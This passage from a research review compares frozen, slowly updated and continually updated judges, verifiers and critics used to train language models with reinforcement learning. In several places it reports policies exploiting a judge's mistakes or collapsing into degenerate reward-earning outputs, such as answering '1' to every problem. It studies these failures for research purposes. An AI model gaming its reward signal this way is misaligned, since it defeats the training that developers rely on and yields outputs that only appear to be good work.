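The judge was also steadier. In one pair of runs with 748 updates, the standard deviation of its accuracy over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the number of times it did worse than guessing fell from six to one. Each judge faced a different policy, so the policies may explain some of the difference.

This is the best-controlled test of preserving old judgments, because the pool is the only planned difference between the runs. But the pool covers only about 16 steps, so a fault that disappears for longer than that also disappears from the judge's training data. The pool therefore slows forgetting but doesn't prevent it, as with a moving anchor.

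The two kinds of replay also differ in where their labels come from. Old comparisons in Ma and colleagues' pool stay valid because the teacher did write the response marked as better. Soft-SVeRL replays the verifier's own verdicts, so it trains the verifier to repeat any errors in them. A penalty on distance from an old judge has the same weakness, because it preserves the old judge's mistakes along with its good judgments. Old examples with trustworthy labels constrain the judge only where there is evidence and leave it free to improve elsewhere.

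### Penalties on the policy

Many systems place a very similar penalty on the policy. ARCO and EvoRubrics use separate terms to penalize the policy and the judge for departing from frozen references. A penalty on the policy does not correct a drifting judge. Chen and Pan tried seven strengths of the policy penalty, and none compensated for a drifting judge.

Zhang and Ba anchor the policy to an EMA of its own weights instead of the usual frozen copy. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 34.8% accuracy on seven datasets with the EMA anchor and 31.2% with the frozen one. In a later comparison of decays, 0.99 worked best, with the anchor updated every ten steps, and it also beat a fixed anchor. With these settings, the anchor trails the policy by roughly 1,000 steps.

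The reward came from checking answers against a key, so there was no learned judge that could drift. The gain is therefore not evidence for or against giving a judge a moving anchor. Freedom to move far helps a policy with a reliable reward, but it would let an ungrounded judge drift without limit.

One method kept the EMA anchor but calculated the KL divergence from the 32 most likely next words, plus an estimate for the rest, instead of from a single sampled word. This raised average accuracy from 34.8% to as much as 42.5%. An older method that also used an EMA anchor, but penalized the divergence of the whole response at once, reached only 10.6%. How distance was measured mattered more here than whether the anchor was frozen or moving. This may also be true for judges, but none of the experiments on judges varies the measure while keeping the anchor the same.

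## Experiments that compare frozen judges with updated ones

A frozen judge is the slowest possible judge, so comparing it with an updated one measures the harm from the most extreme lag. The comparison is weak evidence about a lag of 50 or 500 steps. An intermediate speed may do better than both, as the EMA copy did when Zhang and colleagues used it to label mathematics questions.

### How quickly a judge goes out of date

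*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured staleness without training any policy on the judge. The solutions to be judged were answers to competition mathematics problems from two groups of language models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge sees the pair in both orders and must pick the correct solution both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

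The table shows the judges' accuracy on the newer models' solutions to questions the judges had not trained on. Singh and colleagues trained these judges with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce good examples than bad ones. Here the examples are written verdicts, and known answers determine which are good.

| Judge | Before training | Trained on older models' solutions | Trained on older, then newer | Trained on newer only |
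|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

New judges trained on the newer solutions scored 4.3 to 7.0 points higher than the old judges. On the older models' solutions, the new judges did about as well as the old ones, with differences from −2.3 to +0.7 points.

The old judges were 1.6 to 5.5 points less accurate on newer solutions than on older ones, but that drop isn't a good measure of staleness. The same models were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the newer solutions before any training as judges, so the newer models' mistakes are probably just harder to spot. Comparing two judges on the same solutions avoids this problem.

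Continuing to train the old judge on newer solutions recovered much less accuracy than training a new one from scratch. It regained 3.3 of the 7.0 points for Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral. Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears, but in their results the new judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate. Some of that gap may come from the amount of training, because the continued judges had about 1,000 steps on the newer solutions and the new judges had 2,800.

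This experiment also varied the DPO setting that controls how firmly training holds a model near its starting point, which in continued training is normally the old judge. The table uses the firmer of two settings. With a setting one tenth as strong, Llama's accuracy rose to 38.4%, but Ministral's fell to 53.1% and Mistral's to 62.4%, below the old judges that had never seen the newer solutions. Both still beat the old judges on fresh solutions to questions from the training set. With the weaker setting, they seem to have learned too much about particular questions and too little about judging.

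Freezing a judge lowered its accuracy by only a few points, but the loss could be larger in reinforcement learning, because training would push a policy towards the judge's mistakes and these models were under no such pressure. Agreement between Chen and Pan's frozen image judge and the outside scorers fell much further when a policy trained on the judge's scores.

### A frozen verifier for mathematics answers

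Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, did train a policy against a frozen verifier. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and 14,000 mathematics problems, without the correct answers. The model both solves the problems and verifies its own answers. It writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the next step depends on how many of them agree:

- If at least 60% reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label for training both the policy and the verifier.
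- If fewer than 40% do, the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times, by substituting it back into the problem. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label for both roles. If none passes, training skips the problem.
- In between, the most common answer becomes the label for the policy, and the verifier does nothing.

The verifier therefore learns from problems the policy is confident about and helps with the rest. Li and colleagues compared this system with one whose verifier stayed at the level of the untrained model. Freezing the verifier lowered scores on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy per attempt was 9.8% with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with the updated one. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the frozen verifier and 47.0% with the updated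 one.

The model scored 7.8% and 31.6% on those two measures before training, so training with a frozen verifier barely improved its accuracy and slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve.

The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the policy changed, while the updated verifier's fell almost to zero. The frozen verifier seems to have gone stale, but the near-zero figure probably overstates the updated verifier's accuracy. Only about 70% of the training labels were correct by the end, and a verifier that learned from them is unlikely to be right almost every time. The error rate probably measures how often a verifier disagrees with the labels, including the wrong ones. The benchmark scores don't have this problem because they rely on correct answers.

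Li and colleagues also tested a version of Zhang and colleagues' method that combines reworded questions with an EMA copy of the policy. The table shows average results across six benchmarks.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority vote of the current policy | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Reworded questions and an EMA copy | 37.8% | 54.3% |
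| Votes plus an updated verifier | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Correct answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

The EMA method improved accuracy but made the policy's solutions less varied, so the policy solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given 16 attempts at each. A slow judge evidently doesn't prevent this loss of variety. The system with the updated verifier avoided it partly through a separate bonus for correct-looking solutions of unusual length. Without the bonus, its 16-attempt score on AIME 2025 fell from 47.0% to 32.4%. The table therefore compares whole systems, and only the frozen-verifier test isolates the effect of updating.

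### A judge that falls behind on open-ended tasks

*J-Zero* extends the comparison to tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a resignation email or planning a trip. It argues for updating the judge because, with a frozen judge, the policy can learn only the distinctions that judge already makes. Once the policy's responses are all good by the frozen judge's standard, the scores no longer separate better responses from worse ones, and the policy has little left to learn from.

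The judge starts as a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. One model sets tasks and the policy answers them. The judge then trains on two kinds of comparison, and in each the method of writing the responses determines which one counts as better:

- The policy's answer counts as better than the task-setter's answer to the same task, because only the policy has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the policy's solutions to a few easier subtasks counts as better than its direct answer.

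These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so an answer that the judge overrates doesn't automatically become a good example. The labels can still be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the responses, it agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label in round one and about 66% later. Its agreement with the second kind rose from only 21.1% in round one to more than half from round four, and to 70% to 80% later. Training used equal numbers of each kind, so by this measure only about 55% of the first round's labels were right.

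The table gives the policy's average benchmark scores. Before training, they were 44.9 on tasks with checkable answers and 9.6 on open-ended ones.

| Judge | Checkable tasks, frozen judge | Checkable tasks, updated judge | Open-ended tasks, frozen judge | Open-ended tasks, updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.7 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 52.1 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 22.3 |

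Updating the judge helped in all four comparisons, and it helped more on open-ended tasks. Still, training with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge produced about 70% of the total gain. The policy trained with the frozen judge improved about as much as the one trained with the updated judge for the first three rounds and then stopped improving, while the other continued to improve through round ten. An experiment that ended after three rounds would have shown almost no benefit from updating.

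The updated judge's accuracy also rose slightly on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain came from hard pairs, in which the better response has the plainer style. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on these pairs and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy ones. A judge that gives less weight to style should be harder to exploit. But a 1.3-point gain on a benchmark can't show why the policy improved, and a stronger judge doesn't always train a better policy. The policy trained with the frozen 3-billion-parameter judge averaged 35.8 over both kinds of task, while the one trained with the larger frozen judge averaged 34.5.

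The updated judge still changed quite slowly. In each round it trained for 8 steps and then stayed fixed while the policy trained for 15, so it had only 80 updates in ten rounds. This is closer to a periodic copy than to an online judge, so the experiment supports occasional updates over none but does not test fast ones. *J-Zero* also reports each system's last version before either of its two average scores began to fall, so the results would not show a later decline.

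### Written feedback that adapts to the policy

Some systems give the policy written criticism as well as a score. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads the policy's response and suggests changes, and the policy revises the response. The policy then trains to prefer its successful revisions to its first attempts. The critic also adapts to the policy. Its judge, a frozen model with 120 billion parameters, rewards advice that identifies a real weakness, that the policy follows and that improves the response.

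Kim and colleagues trained one critic entirely on the starting policy, using 6,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on 6,000 revisions. In a second version, they split the same amount of training into three rounds, updating the critic and then the policy in each. The policy's score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with the fixed critic and to 76.7 with the updated one. Three people compared responses to 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the updated version for 36 and the fixed version for 5. There were 8 ties and no majority on the remaining prompt.

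Updating the critic may not explain all of this advantage, because the policy in the three-round version also trained on revisions of its recent responses, while the other policy trained only on revisions of its earliest ones. The newer training data could have helped even if the critic had stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues avoided this confusion by training three critics with the same method and budget, each to help a different policy. They then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The critic that matched this policy raised its score by 3.6 points. Critics adapted to weaker models, with 4 and 3 billion parameters, still helped, but raised it by only 2.8 and 2.3 points. An earlier version of the same policy would usually resemble the current one more than a different model does, so a short lag might reduce the gain less than these mismatches did.

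### When fixed labels worked better than current ones

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found that freezing the judge helped in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes, using the simpler method that Zhang and colleagues compared with their EMA copy. At each step, the model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the current model's majority answer to each problem was used as the label.

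At its best, the policy's accuracy on three sets of competition problems was about double its starting level. On two of the three training sets, this roughly matched the accuracy from training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the policy was writing incoherent text and giving 1 as its final answer to every problem.

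*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this by proving that, for a given problem, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If each problem had its own weights, this would only raise the probability of answers the policy already favoured. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so it can also learn to give one answer to all of them.

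Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and used them as labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and the policy did about as well as it had at its best with labels from the current model. As with Zhang and colleagues' slow copy, the policy could no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

This frozen judge succeeded where Li and colleagues' frozen verifier failed, probably because its task was easier. It only had to check whether an answer matched a stored label, and the label's accuracy stays the same however the policy changes. A verifier can become less accurate as the policy changes because it has to assess answers that the policy hasn't produced before.

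Stored labels, however, never improve, so where the original model's majority answer was wrong, the policy keeps training towards that mistake. Whether updating the labels is worth the risk may depend on how many of the initial labels are correct. Few were correct in Zhang and colleagues' DAPO runs, where the EMA copy's labels worked better than the frozen copy's.

In two other remedies, the current policy still produced the labels. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked, using correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems to find that point. This small sample was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which were chosen without correct answers, by how often the original model's answers agreed. Accuracy didn't collapse even after three passes through this subset, and it came close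 to the accuracy from training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

Training on easy problems may only postpone the collapse. The policy's average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from making its answers more uniform. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still fail. But three passes through a third of the problems take about 1,100 steps, well past the point where training on the full set began to fail.

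Short runs can be misleading because they can miss late failures like these. On Shafayat and colleagues' second, easier set of problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the same failure in a smaller model trained on majority votes on science questions. By step 846, that model was giving 0 as its final answer to quite different problems.

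### What kept the updated judges from drifting

The updated judges that worked well had better protection than the simple majority vote. Singh and colleagues used exact answers to label the solutions, so their judges could safely learn from each new group of models. In Kim and colleagues' system, a much larger frozen model scored the critic's advice. The critic and the policy could still exploit any flaws it had, but it couldn't drift. *J-Zero* had no outside labels, but its judge started from an already good reward model, changed little, and never used its own scores as labels.

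*J-Zero*'s protection depends on the policy answering better than the task-setter. Agreement with those labels fell from 87.9% to about 66%, which suggests that this advantage had shrunk. If it disappeared, that half of the judge's training data would become noise. The labels from subtasks had become more reliable by then, so the judge still had a useful source of training data, but the method does not guarantee that one source will improve as the other declines.

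Li and colleagues relied mainly on a filter that discards problems when the solutions disagree and no answer passes the verifier's checks. This removes many wrong labels, but a filter based on agreement can't catch the worst failure of majority voting. If the policy answered 0 to every problem, all 64 solutions would agree, the system would treat 0 as a confident label, and the verifier would learn to approve it. This didn't happen during one pass through the problems (roughly 440 steps), even though simple majority voting deteriorated over the same period. The filter clearly delayed the failure, but a run this short can't show that the filter prevents it.

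It also isn't always clear how much of a policy's improvement comes from the judge. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works, and some reported gains come from meaningless rewards or from test problems that the model had already seen. Either could raise scores about equally whether the judge is frozen or updated, so the difference between the two conditions is better evidence about updating than the improvement in either one.
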